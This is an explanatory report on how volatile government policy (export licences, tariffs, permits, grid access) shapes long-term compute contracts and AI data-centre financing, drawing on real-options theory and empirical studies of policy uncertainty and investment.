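# How policy volatility shapes long-term compute contracts and AI infrastructure finance

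## Who pays for AI infrastructure, and which government decisions can upset the plan?

AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres and power connections that companies use to train and run AI models. It supplies compute, the processing capacity that AI developers buy as chips or rent in data centres. Building it takes years and a great deal of borrowed money, and many of the contracts run for five to twenty years. Governments decide who may buy the chips, where data centres may be built, how heavily imported parts are taxed and, occasionally, who may use the finished service. They can change some of these decisions within days, so lenders, builders and tenants sign long contracts without knowing which rules will apply for most of the term.

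Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, do much of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined capital expenditure at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before. They expect to spend at least $720 billion in the whole of 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud arm, for example, accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the quarter. Electricity use is also growing. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expects this to roughly double by 2030.

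### Following one dollar

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) divide the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centres and rent out computing capacity, and AI labs that use it to develop models and services. The groups overlap. Google helps design chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI own no large data centres and rent most of the computing capacity they use.

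The biggest companies renting out computing power are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own data centres on several continents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65 percent of the world cloud market. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow against their customers' contracts.

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, traces where the money goes when a business pays Anthropic to use one of its Claude models. Part of it pays the lease on racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google developed with the chip company Broadcom. AI XPV Platform owns the racks. It is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction and holds its assets, contracts and debt. The SPV uses the lease payments to pay interest and principal to its lenders, which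 include funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, Blackstone and several banks. These lenders committed $34.5 billion.

Another part of the dollar goes to Fluidstack, a neocloud that supplies Anthropic with data-centre space and operating services. Fluidstack pays rent to the owner of each building. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the programme, the owners are project companies under the developer TeraWulf, and they use the rent to repay $3.2 billion of construction debt. The five sites together have about $15.2 billion of this debt, for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Some of the dollar also goes to an electricity utility, since power is one of a data centre's main running costs.

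The lenders pay first. The SPV uses their money to pay the chip suppliers, and Anthropic's payments start to flow back up the chain only after the racks arrive. The lenders release the loan in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. They also have a backstop, which is a promise by a stronger company to cover specified payments or losses if the original payer defaults. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent. The suppliers therefore earn money when they sell the chips but could lose some of it years later if the tenant stops paying.

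All of this depends on income that a lender can count on. Customers who rent chips by the hour at a published price can leave at any time, so their rentals are useless as security for a five-year loan. A take-or-pay contract solves this problem by requiring the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity, even if it uses less. For example, a developer that reserves 10,000 chips but needs only 6,000 still pays for 10,000.

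CoreWeave sells most of its capacity this way and borrows mainly against those contracts. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that, at the end of 2025, customers had committed to $60.7 billion in future payments under contracts averaging roughly five years. That was about twelve times the company's revenue for the year, in which it lost $1.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its interest bill was $846 million, against revenue of $3.66 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Owing 23 cents of each dollar of revenue in interest leaves a neocloud little room to absorb lost revenue when a customer cannot take delivery or a site opens late.

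Global Data Center Hub contrasts this with the hyperscalers, which pay for data centres out of operating cash, but that description, accurate for years, is going out of date. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's figures, meaning their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow. Meta is providing only a fifth of the $41 billion for two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Even Microsoft, which still had cash to spare, cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because capacity from outside suppliers was late. Hyperscalers can absorb a shock better than neoclouds can, but they too now depend on buildings owned by others and on multi-year commitments.

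Epoch AI thinks money is not the scarce input for the leading labs, at least in the near term, since lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Yu argues that financing has become the bottleneck, but the two are mostly looking at different borrowers. Anthropic had the backing of Google and Broadcom. One of Yu's cases, a data-centre project in Kenya involving Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42, stalled over payment guarantees for its capacity and the amount of power it would need. Capital is plentiful when a financially strong company backs a project's rent payments, and much harder to find otherwise.

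### Strict, volatile, uncertain and discretionary rules

People who complain about regulation often conflate four properties that can occur separately. Strictness is how much a rule requires. Policy volatility is how often or how far the rules change, however strict they are.

The European Union's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity is strict and fairly stable. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* that data-centre operators must register with a national agency and strengthen their risk management. They face large fines after a breach, and senior managers can be personally liable. But an owner can budget for these duties because they are set out in a published law that covers every operator. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed tighter rules, including fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and operators could read the published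 proposal before any of it became binding.

American terms for selling chips to China have been milder in one respect but far less stable. The Trump administration licensed the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips there in return for 15 percent of the sales, a lighter burden than a ban. But the previous administration had prohibited AI-related exports to China by rule, and the 15 percent came from a bargain with two companies. A seller had little reason to assume that either the permission or the rate would last through a five-year contract.

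Policy uncertainty is investors' inability to predict which rules will apply. Volatility is one cause, but rules can also change predictably. The US Department of Justice announced restrictions on transfers of bulk sensitive data at the end of 2024, introduced auditing and reporting standards in October 2025 and put off enforcement until July 2026, so companies could plan around the dates. Uncertainty can also grow while the rules stay the same. If a town's residents are calling for a moratorium on data centres, a developer can't tell whether the current zoning code will still apply when the building opens.

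Under discretionary policy, officials decide case by case. Their decisions can still be predictable. An agency that always approves the same sort of application, for example, is easy to plan around. But discretion also lets officials treat similar companies differently. Discretion and instability are easily confused because they can occur together, as they did in the Nvidia and AMD licences. The distinction matters for identifying political favour, which means treating a firm better than comparable firms for reasons other than a published general rule. A general rule that changes every year may hurt small companies more than large ones, but political favour requires a decision about a particular company or a rule drawn to fit one.

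### Where government decisions reach a project

Export licences govern the chips, which are the first thing the lenders' money buys. In July 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department began letting the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved Emirati companies buy AI chips without an individual licence for each purchase (Yu). Governments can also use export powers to restrict the finished service. Anthropic took two new models offline on 12 June 2026, the day it received a government directive (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

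Local authorities decide whether to permit a data center's land use and construction, while a utility or grid operator, usually overseen by a public regulator, decides when the site gets power. A refusal or delay by either can leave a company with chips on order and no powered site to install them in. It can also leave the developer without rent, which begins only when it hands over finished capacity.

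Taxes and tariffs change the price of everything in the chain, especially hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the United States imports a large share of its hardware because factories in Asia make most of the chips and assemble many of the servers. Google reported that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment. A tariff on imported servers would therefore apply to the larger part of that spending.

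Governments also act on individual companies. They screen foreign investors through bodies such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, grant licences to individual applicants, and send directives to specific companies. These decisions are especially difficult for lenders because repayment depends on the tenant's ability to pay. Lenders can inspect a building or count the racks, but an order that cuts off the tenant's customers reduces income even though the collateral is intact.

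Yu, who spent more than two decades underwriting capital-intensive assets, doubts that legal permission often holds a project up. In his experience, advisers usually find a way around legal obstacles, and the harder problems are substations, the queue for grid connections, cooling water and loans that outlast customer contracts. His view is a useful corrective to the attention that export licences get, but a weaker argument against the importance of government, because public bodies also influence the grid queue and the water supply.

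### How long things last

The parties to a project work to very different clocks.

| What | How long | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and plant | 7 to 40 years | Google's accounting lives, in Fitzgerald |
| Building lease | 10 years, with two optional extensions of 5 years | Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, in Epoch AI |
| Servers, including AI chips | 6 years | Google's accounting life, in Fitzgerald |
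| Chip lease | 5 years | Anthropic's TPU racks, in Epoch AI |
| Debt maturity | Varies by deal; riskier if it exceeds the customer contract | Yu |
| Wait for a grid connection | Years | Yu |
| Electoral term | 4 years for a US president, 2 for the House of Representatives | US Constitution |
| Government directive | Same day to take effect; 18 days until its withdrawal | Anthropic's models, in ABC News and Miller |

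Any five-year chip lease spans at least one American presidential election. A ten-year building lease spans two or three, and a tenant that takes both extensions will pay rent through five elections. The building lease at Lake Mariner runs twice as long as the lease on the TPUs. When the TPU lease ends, someone will have to install a second set of chips, under whatever export rules and tariffs then apply, or keep paying rent for space that earns less.

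Debt varies more than the other entries. If a loan matures after the customer contract ends, the lender depends on the tenant renewing or a new one replacing it, and a change in the rules during the contract can make both less likely. Matching the loan's length to the contract's removes most of that risk but makes annual repayments larger.

Delay costs more for chips than for buildings. A six-month delay uses up a twelfth of a server's six-year life but only an eightieth of a building's forty-year life. Google spent somewhat over $30 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026. Equipment worth that much, depreciated evenly over six years, loses more than $400 million in value each month, whether it is running or stored until a permit is issued.

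## When does uncertain policy delay investment, and when does it speed it up?

Companies lose money on idle equipment, which gives them a reason to build quickly. Uncertainty about the rules gives them a reason to wait, because an empty data hall has little value to anyone else if policy turns out badly. Economists have studied this choice since about 1980, and in their models it depends mainly on what a company would learn by waiting and what the wait would cost.

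Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which appeared as a journal article in 1983, assumes that an investment cannot be undone and that information about its returns keeps arriving. An investor who commits now may learn next year that the investment was a mistake, while one who waits loses output or pays more for construction. An investor should therefore commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of learning that the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The rule does not depend on risk aversion, so it also holds for investors who are indifferent to risk or enjoy it.

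### The option to wait

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build. It will be worth 130 if the government settles on a favourable policy, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 otherwise. Its expected value is 110, so building now has an expected gain of 10. The usual business-school rule, to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, implies that the firm should build now.

But suppose the firm can wait a year until it knows the policy. It then builds only after good news, for a gain of 30. At a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 / 1.1 = 16.4 today. That is 6.4 more than building now, even though the project is profitable on average. In this example of Bernanke's rule, the delay costs the firm 1.6 in discounting but avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 8.

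If the outcomes are instead 140 and 65, the average is still 110 and building now still gains 10, but waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 / 1.1 = 21.8. The added uncertainty makes delay more attractive.

Nearly all of that effect comes from the bad outcome. If only the good outcome improves, from 130 to 140, the advantage of waiting falls from 6.4 to 5.8, because waiting postpones a larger profit. If only the bad outcome worsens, from 80 to 65, the advantage rises to 12.4. Bernanke had also found that only unfavourable news gives a reason to wait. Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, likewise finds that changes confined to high-profit outcomes may not change the point at which a firm invests. A company whose project would be worth at least 105 under any likely policy has no reason to wait, even if the policy is heavily disputed.

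Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the right to build with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the project's cost. Here the option is worth 16.4, so building now costs 116.4 in full, more than the 110 the project is worth. In Pindyck's own example, an $800 widget factory gains $300 if the firm builds today and $386 if it waits a year to see where prices go. Waiting would still be better if the firm sold the widgets forward, because a hedge evens out the returns but doesn't restore the option not to build.

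This value, the option to wait, is the subject of Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*. In the standard model a project's value moves up and down continuously, and the firm should invest only once that value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and δ is the income the firm loses by waiting a year, as a share of that value. With r and δ at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should build. If the firm loses 20 percent a year by waiting instead of 4, the project needs to be worth only about 1.12 times its cost. A firm that loses a lot by waiting should therefore behave almost as the business-school rule recommends.

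Waiting is also worthwhile only if the firm learns something from it. If the firm learned nothing in a year, waiting would be worth 10 / 1.1 = 9.1, and it should build at once. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not affect the decision unless it is likely to shrink soon. So a single pending decision, such as an election or a court ruling, should have a different effect from rules that change every few months. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that knows a tax reform is coming but does not know the new rate. The firm stops investing, accumulates cash and projects, and carries out the projects in a burst after the announcement. When rules change constantly, there is no such announcement to wait for. Investors can infer little from this year's export rule about the rule in year four of a contract, so they have to build at a price that covers the risk or go elsewhere.

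### Paying for doubt

Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, calculated how much extra return investors might need when a reform could be reversed. Governments in heavily indebted countries had reformed their economies, but private investors had barely responded. In Rodrik's model, an investor pays a cost to move capital into a favoured activity and another to leave if the government later reverses a large reform. The investor needs an extra annual return equal to the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the sum of the two costs, on top of the return needed to cover the ordinary cost of entering.

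Rodrik supposes that entering and leaving an investment together cost three-quarters of the capital. A 10 percent yearly chance of policy reversal then has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the annual return, and a 20 percent chance the same effect as a 15-point tax. Even a generous reform that raises returns by 10 points would discourage investment if it replaced a completely secure policy and had more than a 13.3 percent yearly chance of being reversed.

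Rodrik did not measure the three-quarters figure but assumed it because he thought it reasonable. Still, the calculation can be used to compare strict rules with volatile ones. On these numbers, an investor would prefer a permanent rule costing 5 points a year to a permission that costs nothing but has a 10 percent chance of being cancelled each year. Over a five-year chip lease, the chance of cancellation is about 41 percent.

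After a small policy reversal, investors keep their capital in place if leaving would cost more than accepting the worse rule. A temporary tax break can therefore result in permanent data centres. Investors know this beforehand and still ask for compensation.

A government that wants investment quickly can try to remove uncertainty about its policy, but this costs money. In the opening example of *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026), a firm pays 6 for a project that earns 1 in each of two periods, plus any government subsidy. Each unit of subsidy will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, depending on its finances. The cheapest promise is a subsidy of 8 if each unit costs 1 and nothing if each unit costs 2, at an expected cost of 4. But the firm would then wait to learn the cost before investing. To make it invest at once, the government has to promise 5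 if each unit costs 1 and 3 if each unit costs 2. The average subsidy is the same, but the expected cost rises to 5.5.

The extra 1.5 arises because the government cannot make the subsidy conditional on when the firm invests. A deal with one company can include that condition, so governments that bargain with companies individually have less need to keep their general rules steady, at least for those companies.

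### When delay costs more than a mistake

In the earlier example, the project is worth 130 or 80. If a year's delay takes 15 off its value under good policy, perhaps because the best tenant has signed with someone else, waiting is worth 0.6 × 15 / 1.1 = 8.2. Building immediately is worth 10, so the firm builds. The two choices are equal when 0.6 × (30 − d) / 1.1 = 10, so the break-even cost of delay, d, is about 11.7. Greater uncertainty can still make waiting the better choice. If the outcomes are 140 and 65, waiting is worth 13.6 even with the same loss of 15, so the firm waits.

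Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange argued in 1996 that uncertainty may bring investment forward when a project takes years to build. A firm that waits for good news before starting must then spend years building before it can profit. If it starts early, it is ready when conditions are good, and if they turn bad, it can often stop partway and limit its loss.

Suppose the firm can spend 10 now on land, design and a grid application, spend the other 90 once it knows the policy, and still open on the same date. All amounts are in today's money. If the policy is unfavorable, the firm abandons the project and loses the 10. The plan is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14.

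| Value under good / bad policy | Value lost to a year's delay, under good policy | Build at once | Spend 10 first | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 / 80 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 16.4 |
| 140 / 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 130 / 80 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 8.2 |
| 140 / 65 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 13.6 |

When delay is expensive, starting small is the best choice at either level of uncertainty, and its advantage over waiting grows from 5.8 to 6.4 as the range of outcomes widens. These results depend on the firm being able to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to companies adopting AI, cautions that not every staged project gives the firm an option. The firm's potential loss must be limited, and it must have a real decision to make later. A grid application with a large non-refundable deposit may meet neither condition.

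Later work has produced mixed results on how construction time changes the effect of uncertainty. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified the 1996 model and found that uncertainty reduces investment when construction is short. When construction is long enough, some uncertainty increases investment, but a great deal reduces it. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, long construction times lead firms to build slightly earlier but smaller. In *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), however, uncertainty always delays investment, and by the same amount however long construction takes. Construction time can therefore reverse the usual result that uncertainty delays investment, but whether it does depends on the model's other assumptions.

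Competition is a more dependable reason to invest early, because the option to wait is worth little if someone else can take the project in the meantime. Stokey's firm can wait because its projects are exclusive. She notes that if several investors could take the same project, they would compete to be first and nobody would wait. In the original example, if delay has no other drawback, the firm should build now when the chance of losing the project to a rival within the year is above about 39 percent.

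*The Strategic Exercise of Options* (Grenadier, 1996) models property developers who watch one another in this way. The model helps explain why construction comes in bursts, and why some markets have building booms while demand and property values are falling. A developer may know that conditions are getting worse and still prefer to build before a rival takes the remaining tenants.

Sometimes a firm also invests early to make later investments possible. Dixit and Pindyck's 1995 article *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* gives the example of research and development, which can look unprofitable by itself. The firm in the original example would stop waiting if building now secured an expansion right that was worth more than 6.4 and that it could not get later. An option to expand that the firm would have anyway generally weakens its incentive to invest now, according to *Options,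 the Value of Capital, and Investment*, by Abel, Dixit, Eberly and Pindyck.

Firms can also rush to invest when they expect tighter rules, if acting early exempts them. Suppose any data centre begun this year keeps the favourable policy for good. Building now is then worth 30 for certain, while waiting is worth at most 16.4. Buying chips ahead of a tariff works on the same principle, since the tariff applies to the purchase and not to later use. A rule that also covers existing data centres gives developers no reason to hurry. Much of the spending in a rush would have happened later anyway, so a boom before a deadline is poor evidence that firms like the new policy.

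### The obsolescing bargain

A firm's investment can itself change what a government wants to do. The discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't, and that the firm can learn the government's decision by waiting. The economist Raymond Vernon called this effect of investment the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In Eden, Lenway and Schuler's (2004) summary, the first deal between a multinational company and a host country favours the company because it can still go elsewhere. Once the company has built, its assets become hostages, and the government can impose new conditions, from higher taxes to outright expropriation.

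Suppose an investor spends 100 on a data centre and could recover only 30 by selling it. Before construction, the government must offer terms that leave the investor with at least 100. Afterwards, the investor is better off staying for anything above 30, so up to 70 is open to renegotiation. Delaying construction for a year to see how the government behaves does not help much, because the government has a reason to renegotiate only after the investor has spent the money.

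The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to data centres and chip factories. A government could raise a preferential tax rate, reopen the terms for land or power, or require companies to keep data in the country. India, for example, has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. India holds a general election at least every five years, so at least four will take place before the holiday ends, and any of the resulting governments could regret the promise.

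The World Bank points out that companies routinely invest in heavily regulated places but fear sudden change. They respond to that risk by asking for higher returns, making shorter commitments or staying away. A shorter commitment leaves less for the government to take. An investor who builds one hall and promises a second also gives the government a reason to treat them well until the second is finished. But lenders want contracts that last long enough to repay the debt, so shorter commitments make the project harder to finance. If a tenant signs for five years and the building lasts for forty, the building's owner is still exposed to policy changes after the tenant can leave.

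The theory may not fit data centres as well as it fits mines. The abstract of Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* cites strong evidence that bargains become obsolete in extractive industries. But his data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries showed no inherent tendency for this to happen in manufacturing. A data centre has features of both industries. The building is as immovable as a mine, but its chips need replacing after five or six years, and the replacements come from a few foreign suppliers. A government that demands too much from the operator could be left with ageing servers. Operators should therefore regain some bargaining power each time the chips need replacing, but only if the host country still wants the newest ones.

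### How well the assumptions fit AI

Spending on the building, the substation and the site work is almost entirely sunk, but an owner can install the chips elsewhere. The more of its spending a firm can recover, the less it gains by waiting. In the original example, a firm that could recover 96 of the 100 it invested after bad news would do about as well by building at once as by waiting.

Few owners of AI chips could count on a resale price of 96. Pindyck observed in 1990 that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price, because buyers suspect that something is wrong with them. The resale price also depends on how many owners the bad news affects. If a county blocks one site, the chips are worth nearly as much in the next county. If a national rule cuts off customers for everyone, all the owners want to sell at the same time. Bernanke's paper explains that a second-hand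 market is then little help, because the industry as a whole still has to hold the equipment and the resale price falls to reflect the news. Export rules can make things worse by forbidding owners to sell or move the chips. Pindyck similarly notes that capital controls can trap investors who could otherwise have left.

Delay is very expensive when chips could be earning money. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering AI data centres across the continental United States, and counts the computing lost during construction as a cost. As a minimum, it values that computing at $2.40 an hour per chip, the rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip. At that price, a one-year delay to a facility with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 131 megawatts, would forgo roughly $2.1 billion of rent at full use, before deducting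 running costs. Waits for a grid connection exceed five years in some regions, and gas turbines take four to seven years to arrive.

At those prices, speed matters more than cheap electricity. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current system are rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they are quicker to build. Once Newkirk and colleagues included the cost of computing lost to delay, these systems became the cheapest choice in 85 percent of locations. That figure fell to 55 percent under the assumption that gas plants could arrive sooner. A company that will pay extra for electricity to open earlier will probably also accept more policy risk to do so.

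Delay costs much less for a company that has not yet bought its chips. Bernanke's paper ends with the question of whether a firm should buy the current computer system or wait for a better and cheaper one, and AI developers face the same choice. If they order a year later, they lose a year of sales but get newer chips for their money. After delivery, waiting no longer gets them newer chips. A year in storage costs about 17 percent of a server's price, which is above the break-even of 11.7 on a project costing 100, while an idle building loses only 2.5 percent.

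It can make sense for the same company to wait on developing sites but move quickly on chips. A site with a permit and a power connection belongs to one developer, who can hold it, or several like it, until the rules are clearer. But a large AI lab looking for capacity can sign with any provider that has chips running, so providers know that waiting could lose them the contract.

The case for investing quickly, though, depends on a forecast of demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and they laid cable to match that growth. When the sector crashed in 2002, only 2.7 percent of fibre-optic lines were in use, according to the World Bank. A company that had waited a few years to lay its cable would have lost very little.

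## What have studies found about policy uncertainty and investment?

In theory, policy uncertainty can delay investment or speed it up. Most studies of real companies find delay, with investment falling by 1 to 15 percent depending on the shock and the firms. It is harder to show that uncertainty caused the fall, because governments tend to rethink policy when the economy is weak, and companies invest less in a weak economy regardless of policy.

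### Counting newspaper articles

Researchers can't observe policy uncertainty directly, so they use proxies. The best known is the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis introduced in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). Each month they search ten large American newspapers for articles that contain "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it printed that month, then by the standard deviation of that newspaper's series from 1985 to 2009, so that a newspaper with erratic coverage doesn't dominate the index. They then average the ten newspapers and rescale the result so that its mean for 1985 to 2009 is 100. If the average score was 1.6 in those years and is 2.4 this month, the index is 150.

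The economists chose the index's policy terms through an audit. Teams of students, trained with a 65-page manual, read 12,009 articles and marked those that discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The economists then tested about 32,000 combinations of terms and kept the one with the fewest errors against the students' reading. Across quarters, the computer-generated index has a correlation of 0.86 with an index based on the students' reading. The newspapers' politics make little difference, since an index from the five most Republican-leaning papers has a correlation of 0.92 with one from the five most Democratic-leaning papers.

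Heavy political coverage doesn't necessarily raise the index much. The government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but only about 1 percent mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index hardly moved. The index is weaker at registering falling uncertainty, which was the main subject of only 5 percent of the relevant articles in the audit. Because it counts articles, it also can't distinguish changes that companies fear from those they hope for. A reading of 200 means twice the usual coverage, but not necessarily twice the risk.

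The index is of limited use for studying AI infrastructure, mainly because of what its articles cover. From 1985 to 2014, about 40 percent of them mentioned taxes and fewer than 4 percent mentioned trade policy, so estimates based on those years mostly describe how companies reacted to disputes about taxes and public spending. A zoning fight in one county, or an export licence that one company is negotiating, would barely affect the index.

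### Uncertainty or a weak economy?

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared the index with individual firms' capital spending. When the index doubled, investment rates fell by about 8.7 percent on average, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016). Rates fell significantly more at firms whose investments are hard to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts, and at firms that depend on government spending. This is useful evidence that uncertainty reduces investment, but it doesn't rule out a weak economy as the cause. Heavy manufacturers, for example, own a lot of equipment they can't easily resell and also tend to suffer badly in recessions.

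Baker and colleagues dealt with recessions more directly, using data on 21,636 listed American firms from 1985 to 2012. They compared firms within the same quarter, so anything that affected all of them equally, including a general slump, could not explain the differences between them. Firms in industries that sell more to the federal government cut investment more when the index rose. The index rose by 135 percent between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the estimates imply that this rise reduced the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 percent.

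They also controlled for changes in what the government bought, so the result is not just an effect of budget cuts. The method works fairly well for defence contractors and builders of public works, but it covers only one way policy can affect a company. For the whole economy, they estimate that investment falls 6 percent after a similar rise in the index. That estimate does not compare firms, and they caution that it may not be causal.

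Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, cast more serious doubt on the index. They split each of twelve text-based measures of uncertainty into a part they could predict from recent data on wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP, and a remainder. These data explained more than half of the variation in most of the measures, and only increases in the predictable part were associated with lower investment. The remainder still contained jumps around the attacks of 11 September 2001, the debt-ceiling dispute and presidential elections, but it had no effect on investment in most regressions and a positive effect in some.

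Akey and colleagues' result makes it unsafe to attribute Gulen and Ion's 8.7 percent to uncertainty alone, but they do not conclude that uncertainty is harmless. A weak economy may itself create doubt about policy, in which case the index cannot separate the effect of that doubt from the effect of the economy. The remainder may also be too noisy to reveal a modest effect.

### Events with their own timetable

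Elections offer a way around this problem because many countries fix their election dates years ahead, and different countries vote in different years. Julio and Yook studied national elections in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005 (Cato Institute, 2011). In their 2012 article, they found that firms invested 4.8 percent less in election years on average, after allowing for growth opportunities and economic conditions. In an earlier draft, they also found that firms increased their cash holdings by 5.4 percent in the year before the vote, which suggests that firms were postponing projects and keeping the money ready.

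Countries without an election that year provide a comparison, so a worldwide slump cannot explain the result. The draft also reports larger effects in close elections, but these are harder to interpret. A weak economy could reduce investment and also make the race close by turning voters against the government.

*Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Jens, 2017) addressed this problem by studying elections for governor in American states. Investment fell by 5 percent before elections in general, and by up to 15 percent among the firms most sensitive to politics. To isolate the effect of a close race, Jens used term limits, which prevent some governors from running again and so make the contest more open for a reason unrelated to that year's economy. This correction more than doubled the estimated effect of a close election, because the connection between close races and downturns had been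 hiding part of it. Akey and colleagues, by contrast, found that the economy accounted for the entire effect. The difference suggests that the index measures uncertainty poorly, more than that uncertainty has no effect.

Investment abroad seems to be more sensitive to policy uncertainty than investment at home. In *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* (2013), Julio and Yook found that American companies put significantly less money into their foreign affiliates just before an election in the host country. The drop was larger than the election effect on domestic investment, and larger still in countries more likely to reverse their policies. A hyperscaler deciding whether to build in another country faces a similar choice, but the election studies cannot show how it would respond to export rules, which can change at any time.

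China's entry to the World Trade Organization in December 2001 is a rare case in which the threat of higher tariffs disappeared while the tariffs themselves stayed almost the same. Chinese goods already entered the United States at ordinary tariff rates, which averaged 4 percent in 2000, but only under a temporary arrangement. Without it, the average would have been 31 percent. Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to end the arrangement, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so three times. Joining the WTO made the ordinary rates permanent.

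In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) compared products that faced large threatened tariff increases with products that faced much smaller ones. Between 2000 and 2005, China's exports to the United States grew faster in the industries that had faced the larger threat. Neither other countries' sales to the United States nor China's sales elsewhere followed this pattern, so a general change in American demand or Chinese production is an unlikely explanation. The effect appeared only in industries where exporters had to pay large upfront costs that they could not recover, as expected if uncertainty had led firms to wait before investing. In their model, removing the threat raised China's exports to the United States by about 38 percent, roughly a third of the growth in those years.

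Part of this gain came from a lower expected tariff. If exporters had thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing the arrangement, for example, the expected tariff would have been 6.7 percent, and joining the WTO would have cut it to 4. Handley and Limão estimate that a large share of the gain came from the narrower range of possible tariffs and the rest from the lower expected tariff. That split depends on their model, unlike the comparison between products. Of all these studies, theirs most convincingly separates the effects of uncertainty from those of a weak economy, but it measures exports, so its evidence on investment is indirect.

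### Tariff worries, company by company

Federal Reserve economists Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019), in *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, measured uncertainty for each company, whereas a newspaper index gives every company the same score in a given month. They searched transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives answer analysts' questions, and counted how often words about trade policy appeared together with words about risk or uncertainty. Their main sample has 1,482 firms in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018.

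A year after a firm began to express a typical level of concern about trade policy uncertainty, its capital stock was about 2 percent lower than that of a firm with none. This is a large effect because the average firm in the sample was adding only about 3 percent a year to its capital. Caldara and colleagues compared firms within the same quarter, so a general slump could not explain the difference, and they controlled for cash and stock-market value. Struggling firms might still have blamed trade policy for their own troubles, but two results are evidence against this explanation. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers removed the controls for each firm's prospects, and talk of trade policy that didn't mention uncertainty had a smaller and less precisely estimated effect. Across industries, uncertainty about trade had a significant effect on investment, while the new tariffs of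 2018 did not.

The effect on the whole economy was much smaller because most firms weren't worried. The share of firms in the sample that mentioned trade uncertainty rose from 2.8 percent in 2017 to 13.2 percent in 2018. Multiplying that increase by the effect on each firm, and allowing for the weight of these industries, gives about $23 billion of lost investment, or 1 percent of American business investment. A separate estimate from economy-wide data since 1960 gives a 1 to 2 percent fall in investment.

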